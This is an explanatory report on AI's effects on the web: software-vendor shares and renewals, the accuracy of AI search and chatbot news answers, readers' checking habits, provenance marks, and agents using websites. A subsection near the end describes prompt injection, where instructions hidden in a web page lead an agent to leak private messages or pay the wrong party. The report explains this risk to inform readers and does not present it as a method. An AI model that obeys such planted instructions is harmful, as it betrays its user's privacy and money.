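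Google's lawyers seemed to contradict Reid a month after her statement. In a September 2025 filing in the US government's case over Google's advertising technology, they wrote that the open web was "already in rapid decline". Google later said the sentence referred only to display advertising on the open web, meaning the banners and pictures shown beside a site's content. This is plausible, because the case was about that kind of advertising. Alphabet's results for the same quarter also showed falling revenue from ads on other companies' sites, while its search advertising grew. Padilla and colleagues had found the same split among chatbot users in 2023, who saw fewer display ads but about as many search ads. However, for a site that depends on display advertising, a decline in that market is nearly as serious as a decline in visits.

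## Whether companies are replacing the software they buy

A company that wants to leave its payroll vendor usually has to wait for a contract to end, move years of records and retrain its staff, so it can't switch as quickly as someone who stops visiting a website because Google answers their questions. In early 2026, investors sold software shares because they expected AI to take away the vendors' customers. By December, three large vendors of business software were still reporting higher sales, and few customers had visibly left. But contracts delay any losses, and sales figures are a poor measure of how many seats customers pay for.

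### The fall in software shares and the recovery

The sell-off began in late January. It sped up after Anthropic released tools that help people with complex legal, sales and marketing tasks, according to *Software Shares Survive the AI Retreat* (Herbert, 2026), a Financial Times article that Al Bayan published in Arabic.

In *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, Sunil (2026) describes two fears behind the selling of software stocks. The first, nicknamed the "SaaSpocalypse", is that companies might use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build cheap copies of the software they rent. The second is that AI might let companies employ fewer people, so they would need fewer user licences.

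Investors also sold shares in companies that mainly provide data. S&P Global and Thomson Reuters fell in February because of worries about Claude's ability to analyse data and regulatory filings, Barron's reported in *The AI End for Software and Services Stocks Isn't Nigh*. Many filings are public, so a customer with a good enough AI might extract the figures itself instead of paying for them.

Published figures for the fall and the recovery differ because they cover different companies and dates. The fund in the table holds shares in many North American software companies, and its figures come from *Software stocks bounce back* (Carew, 2026).

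| What was measured | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 software and services index | Late January to April low | Down more than 26% |
| iShares software fund | Start of 2026 to its lowest point | Down 30% |
| iShares software fund | April low to early June | Up nearly 42% |
| iShares software fund | Start of 2026 to early June | Down less than 2% |
| S&P 500 software companies | Start of 2026 to late November | Slightly down |

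A share that falls 30 percent, from $100 to $70, has to rise 43 percent to get back to $100, so a 42 percent rise would not quite make up the loss.

In early October the S&P index reached its highest level since November 2025, after its best quarter in six years. Analysts had raised their forecast for the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8 to 20.6 percent. Software shares then lost some of these gains.

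The recovery left out several of the best-known vendors. By late November, shares in Salesforce and Adobe were still down more than 30 percent for the year, and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, was down 58 percent. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had risen 72 and 89 percent, because AI helps attackers break into computers and customers are spending more on defence. Kirk Materne, an analyst at Evercore ISI, wrote that the market had "stopped pricing software as a single asset class", according to Morningstar's *Software stocks have rarely seen such divergent performances*.

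### How shares can fall before any customer leaves

Investors value a company by the profits they expect it to make over many years. A simple formula, which assumes that profits grow at a steady rate for ever and that the company pays them all out, is

value = *P* / (*r* − *g*)

where *P* is next year's profit, *r* is the yearly return that investors demand and *g* is the rate at which they expect profits to grow.

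Suppose a software company will make $100 million next year. If investors demand a 10 percent return and expect 5 percent growth, they will pay $100 million divided by 0.05, the difference between the two rates, or $2 billion. If they read about a new AI tool and lower their growth forecast to 3 percent, they will divide by 0.07 and pay $1.43 billion, even though the company hasn't lost any customers. That is a 29 percent drop, about as much as software shares fell in early 2026.

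The recovery in software shares is equally weak evidence that customers stayed. Some of the money came from investors who had become nervous about chip makers. Herbert reports that custody records from State Street, a bank that holds shares for large institutions, show those institutions selling chip shares in November and buying software shares. A strategist at Deutsche Bank told her that investors now viewed chip makers as they had viewed software companies six to nine months earlier.

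### What the vendors reported in the autumn

ServiceNow sells software for handling requests inside a company, such as an employee asking for a new laptop, and Workday sells personnel and finance software. ServiceNow, Workday and Salesforce all reported growing revenue in their latest quarters, which ended on September 30 for ServiceNow and October 31 for the other two. The figures below come from Wheatley (2026), *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*; Riley (2026), *Workday shares fall as soft subscription forecast overshadows third-quarter beat*; and JRJ (2026), *ServiceNow Q3 Earnings Call*.

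| Company | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier | Forecast growth for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | $11.63 billion | 13% | 8–10% |
| ServiceNow | $4.11 billion | 20.5% | 21.5% (subscriptions only) |
| Workday | $2.71 billion | 11.2% | 10% (subscriptions only) |

These companies would struggle to grow at such rates if customers had left in large numbers. But some of the growth came from acquisitions. Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce bought in November 2025, added $470 million to the quarter's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without it, Salesforce would have grown by between 8 and 9 percent. The lower forecast is less alarming than it looks because the year-earlier figures will now include Informatica too. Investors were still disappointed, and the shares fell more than 10 percent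 in after-hours trading.

ServiceNow also made acquisitions in 2026, including the security company Armis. The cost of these deals helped cut its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, from 17 percent to 9.5 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *ServiceNow Q3 2026*. Falling profits at these software companies are therefore poor evidence that demand is falling.

#### Renewals and contracts

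A vendor's revenue can stay steady for some time after customers decide to leave. Suppose all its customers have three-year contracts, a third of which end each year. If 15 percent of customers decide to leave at the first opportunity, the vendor loses only 5 percent of its revenue in the first year. It could then report almost the same revenue by raising prices 5 percent for everyone else.

If companies were replacing the software they buy, it would show up early in renewals. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, said in August that attrition, the business a vendor loses when customers cancel or cut back, was "near its lowest level ever", according to Schwab Network. In December he said that Salesforce had lengthened its contracts with customers of all sizes. Companies that planned to replace Salesforce soon would have little reason to sign longer contracts, unless they got a large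 discount.

Vendors also publish the revenue that customers have already committed to pay. At ServiceNow, the amount due within 12 months was up 20.5 percent, but the company expected that growth to slow to 18.5 percent, as TMTPost reports in *ServiceNow Plunges More Than 24% After Earnings*. Other outlets reported a much smaller fall in the shares than that headline does. Salesforce expects its equivalent figure to grow by 9 percent, less than the 11 percent analysts had hoped for.

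Customers' commitments to Workday give more reason for doubt. The amount due within 12 months grew by 12.3 percent, to $9.2 billion, but total commitments grew by only 6.1 percent, to $27.5 billion, which implies that commitments beyond the next year grew by about 3 percent. Customers may be signing shorter contracts because they don't know what they will need in 2029, or fewer large contracts may have happened to come up for renewal.

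#### Seats and AI sales

Benioff called the seats that customers buy for their employees "durable", but he sells them, and revenue alone is not enough to confirm his claim. A vendor that loses a tenth of its seats and raises the price of the rest by 12 percent will report slightly higher revenue.

Workday's AI products are selling, but they are still a small part of its business. New AI contracts signed in the quarter are worth nearly $150 million a year. That is more than three times as much as a year earlier, but only about 1.5 percent of the subscription revenue Workday expects for the full year. More than 2,200 of its core customers have bought at least one AI product. ServiceNow is targeting $1.7 billion in new AI contract value for 2026.

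Some of this money would have gone to the same vendors anyway. Morgan Stanley analysts concluded that Workday's AI sales so far mostly shift spending within customers' existing budgets and do not yet lift the company's overall growth, according to CNFOL's *Morgan Stanley: Workday's Q3 Results Shine, but AI Struggles to Lift Overall Growth* (2026). For example, a customer that drops an ordinary add-on to pay for an AI one increases a vendor's AI revenue but not its total revenue.

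The vendors are also changing how people use their products. In October Workday made Sana, an AI interface, the home screen of its software. Salesforce has released a connection to ChatGPT that lets a salesperson update customer records by talking to the chatbot. Salesforce loses little from this as long as the employer buys a seat for each person who connects through ChatGPT.

### A customer that did leave

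The best-known company to have dropped a major vendor is Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna had stopped using Salesforce, and many people concluded that AI had replaced it. In March 2025 he explained that Klarna had gathered data scattered across many SaaS products into its own system, rather than replacing Salesforce with a language model. Its engineers built the system partly with other companies' software.

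Siemiatkowski doubted that many companies would follow Klarna, and thought a few SaaS vendors were more likely to take over the business of the other vendors. Klarna is also an unusual customer because it is a technology company with many engineers, and it had a strong interest in presenting itself as a leader in AI before it went public. Klarna showed that a large company can leave Salesforce, but an insurer or a hospital group would find this much harder to do.

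Small replacements are harder to count because nobody announces them and the vendors may be private companies that publish no results. For example, a team of six might cancel a $40-a-month survey tool because one of them has made a substitute with Claude. Such losses could be common without affecting Salesforce or Workday, whose products hold records that many departments share.

### If agents reduce the number of seats

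A vendor can lose revenue without losing the customer. A firm that pays $100 a month for each of 200 seats spends $240,000 a year. If agents take over much of the routine work and the firm halves the number of employees who need the software, it pays for only 100 seats, and the vendor loses $120,000 a year. The firm may use the software more than before, because its agents read and update records all night.

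The vendor could double the price of a seat, but that would give the firm a good reason to look elsewhere. It could also charge for what the agents do, in one of two ways:

- With usage pricing, the customer pays for each action, request or conversation. If the firm's agents make 60,000 requests a year, a charge of $2 per request brings in the missing $120,000. Salesforce chose this approach when it launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 a conversation.
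- With pricing by result, the customer pays only when the agent completes the job. If the agents complete 70 percent of those 60,000 requests without human help, the vendor has to charge about $2.86 for each success to collect the same amount.

Each pricing method shifts a risk between the buyer and the vendor. Under usage pricing, the buyer pays for failed attempts, and its bill can jump in a busy month. Pricing by result protects the buyer from paying for failures, but the buyer and vendor have to agree on what counts as a result. For example, if a customer-service agent gives a wrong answer and the caller hangs up in frustration, the software may record the case as resolved.

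Usage pricing also changes the vendor's costs. Serving one more employee who opens a few screens a day costs a vendor very little, but an AI model uses computing power for every request. If each of the 60,000 requests costs the vendor 50 cents, it spends $30,000 to earn the $120,000, so its profit is still lower than before even though its revenue has recovered.

A vendor can collect these charges only if customers use its agents or if it can charge for access by other companies' agents. Salesforce has been buying companies that automate the work of its own users. During its latest quarter it closed a $3.6 billion purchase of Fin, a customer-service start-up, and it has agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which also automates customer service. If a customer needs fewer seats for its service staff, Salesforce would rather sell it the replacement than lose the revenue to a rival.

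### If a company builds its own

The same invented firm could instead cancel all 200 seats and have an AI write its own version. Suppose the new program costs $90,000 to build, mostly for employees' time specifying and testing it. Hosting and AI fees cost $30,000 a year, and a full-time maintainer costs $180,000 a year in pay and benefits. The saving depends mainly on how much maintenance the program needs.

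| Yearly amounts | One full-time maintainer | Half of one maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's bill avoided | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Maintainer | $180,000 | $90,000 |
| Hosting and AI fees | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Saving | $30,000 | $120,000 |
| Time to recover the $90,000 building cost | 3 years | 9 months |

The project is barely worthwhile if it needs a full-time maintainer. One serious mistake, such as sending hundreds of customers the wrong invoice, could cost as much as the project saves in several years. It looks attractive if maintenance takes only half of one person's time, provided that the maintainer has other useful work and someone can cover their holidays.

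In this example, AI has already made the program cheap to write. Even if writing it cost nothing, the firm with a full-time maintainer would save only $30,000 a year. AI therefore has to reduce the cost of maintenance before many firms of this size will build their own software. It may well do so, because agents can already fix faults and update code, but someone still has to check the fixes.

Cutting seats also makes building a replacement less attractive. If agents have halved the firm's seats, its bill is only $120,000. Its own version would then cost $90,000 a year more than the vendor's with a full-time maintainer, and the same with a half-time one, so the firm would never recover the cost of building it. A vendor that loses seats may therefore be less likely to lose the customer altogether.

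Larger customers have more to gain. A company with 2,000 seats at the same price pays $2.4 million a year, and could hire five maintainers for $900,000. But it would probably get a discount, and it would need a more complicated program to handle the unwritten exceptions and approvals that Amble describes. A firm with 20 seats pays only $24,000 and could not justify even a part-time maintainer, although it might manage with a simple tool that nobody maintains.

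A company can also save money by showing its vendor that it could build its own software, even if it never does. If the 200-seat firm shows its vendor a working prototype and gets a 20 percent discount, it saves $48,000 a year and has nothing to maintain. That is more than it would save by building the program and employing a full-time maintainer. AI could therefore reduce what vendors earn even while their renewal rates remain high.

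### Whether cheaper code leads to more software

If AI is making software easy to replace, people should be finishing many more programs. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan School of Management, September 2026).

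At the top of that range, coding activity is 180% higher than before AI and releases are 30% higher, so each release now involves more than twice as much coding activity. Some of the extra work may go into better programs, and some into experiments that developers abandon. The gap also fits Evans's view that writing code was never the hardest part of business software.

The finding is less informative about companies that build software for their own use. A program a firm writes for its own 200 employees may never be counted among published releases, and nobody outside the firm will download it. Private replacements could therefore be growing in number faster than releases.

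404 Media reported in October 2026 that mostly functional AI-written clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office programs had appeared. Existing programs are convenient for an AI to copy because it can compare its version with the original and keep correcting the differences, which it can't do for a firm that wants something new.

The clones weaken the argument that large programs are too complicated to copy. But free alternatives to Office have existed for more than two decades, and Microsoft still sells it. Companies pay for support and for files that open correctly on their customers' computers. Their lawyers are also unlikely to approve a clone while its copyright status is uncertain. Freelance designers who pay for Adobe's programs themselves have fewer of these concerns, so Adobe may be more likely to lose freelancers than companies.

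Forecasts of when replacement might become common vary by several years. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, says the SaaSpocalypse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street expected. The research firm Gartner thinks large-scale replacement is unlikely before 2030. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management thinks new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to traditional vendors in the second half of 2027. More computing power would let companies run more agents to write, test and repair their own programs.

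## Whether people can rely on answers without seeing the sources

Someone who asks a chatbot how much a visa costs can usually check the answer only against the pages it came from. On a web page, they can see who published the information, when, and what else is on the site. A fee on the immigration office's page deserves more trust than the same fee in a four-year-old forum post.

A generated answer merges several web pages into one fluent paragraph, so the reader may not know which page each sentence came from. The answer can also include a claim that appears on none of the pages. For example, it might combine a page about student visas with one about work visas and give a student the work visa fee. Critics conclude that people cannot safely rely on AI search unless they open the sources. AI companies point out that they provide links so people can check. Which side is right depends on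 how often the answers are wrong and whether people notice the errors.

### Three ways an answer can mislead

The audit of AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues contains an example of each problem:

- **A false statement.** One Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon. The pages it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- **A statement that its citation does not support.** Another Overview listed the site AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, so a reader who followed the links could not confirm the claim, even if it was true.
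- **A disagreement presented as settled.** A third Overview dated a film to 2024, although one of its sources gave 2023 and another 2024.

Chatbots also make mistakes about people's rights, which can do more harm than giving the wrong year for a film. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated information as current. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) similarly describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement.

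### How often AI Overviews match their sources

Xu and colleagues used a language model to split the 7,583 Overviews in their sample of trending searches into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its Overview cited. The cited pages supported 89 percent of the claims. Another 7 percent appeared in none of the cited pages, 2.7 percent contradicted a cited page, and 1.4 percent concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed.

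Most Overviews make about a dozen claims, so even a small error rate per claim affects many Overviews. Only 42 percent had support for every claim, and about 3 percent had support for fewer than half.

Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 model verdicts they checked, but the audit probably still overstates the share of unsupported claims. The researchers could not read cited pages on social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall from 11 to about 5 percent. Weather forecasts and school-closure notices had also changed by the time the researchers fetched the pages. But the audit measured only whether Overviews agreed with their sources, so an Overview that accurately repeated a wrong page passed.

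The quality of the sources therefore matters too, and two large studies disagree about it. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 across 243 countries, which produced 2.8 million AI and traditional results. AI answers cited more low-credibility sources and fewer high-credibility ones than traditional results did. Xu and colleagues found that the sites Overviews cited were more credible, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results.

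The teams' different credibility ratings are unlikely to explain the conflict, because Xu and colleagues got the same result when they switched to the database that Aral and colleagues had used. Google may have improved its choice of sources by 2026, or trending US searches may bring up better sources than the other team's queries did. The comparison also depends on which links a person would have opened. The first ordinary result averaged 0.78, slightly more than the Overview's sources for the same searches, so someone who opens only the top link would not get more credible sources, on average, from an Overview.

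Aral and colleagues also found that AI answers varied less than traditional results in every category of information. That is harmless when a question has one right answer, but when the answer is contested, readers are more likely never to learn of the dispute.

### How chatbots handle the news

News is a harder test, because the chatbot has to find pages published after its training ended. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well chatbots answer questions about news. Broadcasters in Belgium, Canada and other countries judged answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them and a sourcing problem in 31 percent, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

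The assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test. In the full report, the EBU and BBC compare only answers that the BBC judged, and the share with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for a way to continue the research on a rolling basis, but coverage in July 2026 still relied on the 2025 figures, which describe models that the companies have since replaced.

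In a newer study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots that could search the web. Each day for two weeks in February 2026, they asked the chatbots multiple-choice questions generated from that day's BBC stories in six languages. Four of the chatbots answered more than 90 percent correctly, although the BBC had reported the events only hours earlier.

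The chatbots scored lower under conditions closer to real use. When the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions, even the best systems' scores fell by 11 to 13 percent. When a question contained a subtle false premise, as it might if a reader misremembered a story, accuracy fell to between 19 and 70 percent, depending on the chatbot. All the chatbots did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

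More than 70 percent of the errors arose because the chatbot failed to find the right page. When it did find the page, it almost always gave the right answer. Readers should be able to catch some of these errors by glancing at the links, which may lead to a different story. Accurate answers therefore also depend on somebody publishing a good page that the chatbot can reach. BBC stories are unusually easy to find, so the results are probably better than they would be for a small local paper.

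The evaluation company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about current affairs. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, Claude had the best average source quality, but 41 percent of its answers still contained a false claim. Many of the errors were precise figures that a user would have little reason to doubt. Gemini, for instance, put the 2026 rise in certain Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65 to 67 percent, when the approved average was about 22 percent.

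These rates look much worse than the 2.7 percent of Overview claims that contradicted a source, partly because they are percentages of answers rather than claims. If every answer makes 13 claims, and each claim has an independent 3 percent chance of being false, about a third of answers will contain at least one false claim.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

A model that doesn't know something can admit it or guess. To measure how often models guess, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate." Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate can be misleading if people take it for a share of all answers. It is based on *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics.

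| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows a lot, often guesses | 60 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| Knows little, rarely guesses | 20 | 8 | 72 | 10% |

The first model has a rate of 60 percent but is wrong on only 24 percent of the questions. It is also far more useful, unless a wrong answer would do serious harm.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. A model can have a low rate without knowing much. In September, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis had recorded was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

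These figures are only indirect evidence about AI search, because a model that can read web pages doesn't have to rely on memory. But a tendency to guess still matters when the search fails to find the right page, and most of the errors about BBC stories came from such failures.

### Whether people check, and whether they notice errors

People rarely open the sources that an Overview cites (about 1 percent of the time in the Pew data). The page design may contribute. Chapekis and colleagues note that a phone may display no sources until the user taps "Show more".

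People report checking sources more often than that. One in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links (Reeves, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, 2026). In a survey of staff at a multinational company, 48 percent said they sometimes or often clicked on the sources in a personnel tool's answers (*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce*, 2026). These figures are compatible with Pew's, because someone who opens one source in fifty can truthfully say they click on links.

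People can reasonably leave some answers unchecked, such as a roasting time for chicken. They would be fairly safe if they checked wrong answers more often than right ones, but without help they don't seem to do so. In an experiment described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw plain AI answers were no more likely to verify the wrong ones than the right ones. When the answers included an indication of how uncertain they were, people reported searching the internet for 51 percent of the wrong answers and 40 percent of the right ones.

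Whether people check a chatbot's answers seems to depend more on personal habit than on the question. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered six questions with a chatbot's help. Eighty-two consulted outside sources for all six questions, and 63 for none.

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, measured what happens when people don't look at the source. They gave 917 people questions about short videos. Some could only watch the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant. In the last round, the assistant began to give one group false answers:

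- Among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy was 29 to 32 percentage points lower than without an assistant. They got only about 20 percent of the questions right.
- Among people who had watched it, accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower.
- People in both groups remained about as confident as those who had no assistant.

Participants chose whether to watch, so the more careful ones may have ended up in the second group. The experiment also shows why people skip the source. When the assistant was honest, those who had not watched did 27 to 35 points better than they would have without the assistant's help.

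People learn to distrust a bad assistant only if they find out that it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning problems with an assistant that always argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. People who never learned the correct answers followed the unreliable assistant 48 percent of the time, at least as often as the reliable one.

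Everyday life provides this feedback for some questions but not others. A cook who is given too short a cooking time will find that the chicken is still raw, but someone who reads a wrong account of an election may never learn that it was wrong. Links to sources can also give false reassurance. Aral and colleagues describe a large experiment in which citations increased trust in AI answers even when the citations were wrong or invented.

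Better design could help. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) summarises research in which people who verified the sources became better at judging when to rely on AI answers, though they still relied on them too often. In other studies, people engaged more with evidence when it appeared within the answer, for example in a drop-down panel, than when they had to follow a link.

### Whether ordinary search is more reliable

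Ordinary web pages are often wrong too, so the fair comparison is between an AI answer and what the same person would have learned from a list of links. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, made part of this comparison in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The testers wrote 30 questions about false stories that Russia, China and Iran had recently spread, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, and were less likely than the search engines to leave the falsehood unchallenged. A search engine was counted as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story.

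The AI summaries at the top of search pages left false stories unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did, although Google's Overviews still debunked most of them. This matters because people see these summaries without choosing to use AI. Google objected that questions about such stories are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context and links.

*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Afterwards, both groups believed more true statements and fewer false ones, and the two groups improved by almost exactly the same amount. The trials covered only short sessions, and the participants knew that their task was to research the subject. The results still count strongly against the idea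 that chatbots generally leave people worse informed than search does.

Models are also improving. The best accuracy on Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall rose from 56 percent in March 2026 to 67 percent in September. (The firm removed the easiest questions in October, so later scores aren't comparable.) Progress has been less steady on propaganda. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 percent of the time, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The NPR test suggests that they have recovered since, but it used different questions.

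An agent can also consult more sources than a person would. The median Overview cites eight pages, and few people open eight pages to settle a simple question. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about false stories that had been debunked only on a Turkish page, which a chatbot found and summarised for him. He now prefers to start with AI when looking for sources outside his field. He recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better.

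However, eight pages that all copy the same press release amount to only one independent source. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. If publishers produce fewer reliable pages, AI tools will not make up for the loss by consulting more of the remaining pages.

User satisfaction was about the same with and without Overviews in Agarwal and Sen's experiment. This suggests that errors in Overviews were not common or obvious enough to annoy people. It is not evidence that the Overviews were accurate, because someone who reads the wrong visa fee can be satisfied with the answer until they try to pay. In a study by Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, 12 students rated answers from nine chatbots. Their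 satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some chatbots with poor references, and they clicked on at most about 12 percent of the references.

### Signed records and marks on AI content

If readers can't judge a page by how it looks, they might rely on its provenance, meaning a record of where it came from and how it was made or altered. The main technical standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group of technology and media companies that developed it. For a news photograph, it works as follows:

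1. The camera computes a hash of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It stores the hash with details such as the time and the device.
2. The camera signs this record with a secret key. A certificate identifies whose key it is.
3. If an editor crops the picture, an editing program that supports the standard adds a new signed entry.
4. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signatures. If they match, nobody has changed the file since the last signature.

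A valid record shows who signed the file but doesn't establish that its content is true. A photographer can sign a picture of a staged scene, for example. The record is also easy to lose, since a screenshot of the photograph doesn't contain it. Keeping a record attached to text is even harder, because people copy and reword text all the time. An AI answer that merges five signed articles doesn't carry their signatures, so the reader would still need links to the original passages. Aral and colleagues propose that every significant claim in an AI answer link directly to the passage that supports it.

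A second approach is to mark what machines produce. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it as artificial. Le Hegaret dates this duty to August 2026. The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, including the duties for high-risk AI systems, which now begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

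Article 50 of the EU AI Act exempts AI that merely assists with standard editing. A separate rule in the article requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A lot of machine-written text can therefore appear legally without a label.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24 percent of web pages contain AI-written or AI-edited text. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9 percent of newly published articles were partly or wholly AI-generated. Small local papers used AI the most, and newspapers rarely disclosed its use.

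A missing mark tells a reader little about a page. The author may have used a model that adds no marks, reworded the text until the mark disappeared, or written it without AI. If 24 of 100 pages contain AI text and 10 of those carry a mark, 14 of the 90 unmarked pages still contain AI text. Seeing no mark therefore lowers the chance that a page contains AI text only from 24 percent to about 16 percent. Le Hegaret concludes that there is no way to guarantee that a machine did not generate something. Marks are therefore most useful when they are present, while signatures mainly help publishers who want to prove that a page is theirs.

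### Instructions hidden in web pages

A dishonest page may mislead an AI agent just as it may mislead a person, but it may also cause the agent to do something its user never asked for. A language model receives both the user's request and the page as text, and nothing in that text reliably separates the two. If the page contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if it came from the user.

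Le Hegaret compares this to an older kind of attack, in which someone inserted code into a website to steal visitors' data. Now the attacker may need only ordinary text in a page, a document or another program's reply. Whether the attack works depends on how the agent treats text from strangers and on what it has permission to do.

Users can reduce the risk of delegating to an agent by limiting its permissions, but the agent can then do less for them. An agent that compares hotels without access to any accounts can at worst recommend a bad hotel. If the same agent can read its user's email and spend their money, a malicious page could lead it to reveal a private message or pay the wrong person. A user who withholds that access has to make the booking themselves. They can also require the agent to ask before it pays, but this helps only if they examine the request, and someone who has not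 seen the hotel's page may have no reason to suspect a problem.

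## Whether agents can act on websites and apps, and who allows it

An agent with its user's permission to book a hotel room can still fail because it can't use the hotel's website or because the hotel blocks it. Agents became much better at using computers in 2026, but companies can still refuse them access. In September, Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, from its shop.

### How well agents use pages made for people

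In *La web agéntica ya está aquí*, the Spanish version of a November article for MIT Technology Review, Huckins (2026) says that the web of agents has already arrived. Corky (2026), in a forum post titled *The Agentic Web Is Here*, quotes her judgement that agents can navigate the human web almost "just as readily as we can". Huckins also quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, as saying that people thought they had to build a bridge for agents, but the agents "were able to cross the bridge already".

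The bridge is a special connection, such as WebMCP, that lets an agent use a site without operating its pages as a person would. In the essay *Qui pilote les agents ?*, which draws on the article, Guillaud (2026) says that developers can increasingly do without such connections because models have improved. Websites would then have less control over agents, which can use anything a page offers to people unless the site blocks them completely.

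Parekh (2026), in *AI Agents at the App Store Gates*, reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, tried to book Airbnb homes through two agents, Muse and Instinct, and said that it did not work very well. He said hotels worked only a little better. Chesky has a reason to be critical, since he would prefer people to use Airbnb's own app, but he was describing agents that the public could use in autumn 2026.

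Both accounts can be right, because an agent that handles nearly every step correctly may still fail many tasks. Suppose a booking takes 20 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete about 67 percent of bookings. If it improves to 99.5 percent per step, it will complete about 90 percent. A small improvement that is hard to notice on any single page can therefore make an annoying product useful.

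The results also depend on the model. The consultancy Merj has tested agents on websites since November 2025, and Zecchini (2026) warns in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* that a task that failed in December may now succeed, and that a new model may fail in a new way. He argues that agents do better on sites that follow web standards and work well for people with disabilities. For example, a clear text label that helps blind users understand what a button does also helps an agent.

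AI agents' scores on whole computer-based jobs have risen steeply. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These projects are much harder than booking a room, but they don't test whether an agent can get through an unfamiliar checkout page.

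### How many people use agents

Mark Zuckerberg said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in Muse's first month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, October 2026). That is fast for a new product, but setting up an account takes less commitment than giving an agent errands every week.

OpenAI's Dots have been open to ordinary subscribers only since December 2. Faisal reports that ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, but that is how many people might get access to a Dot, not how many have used one.

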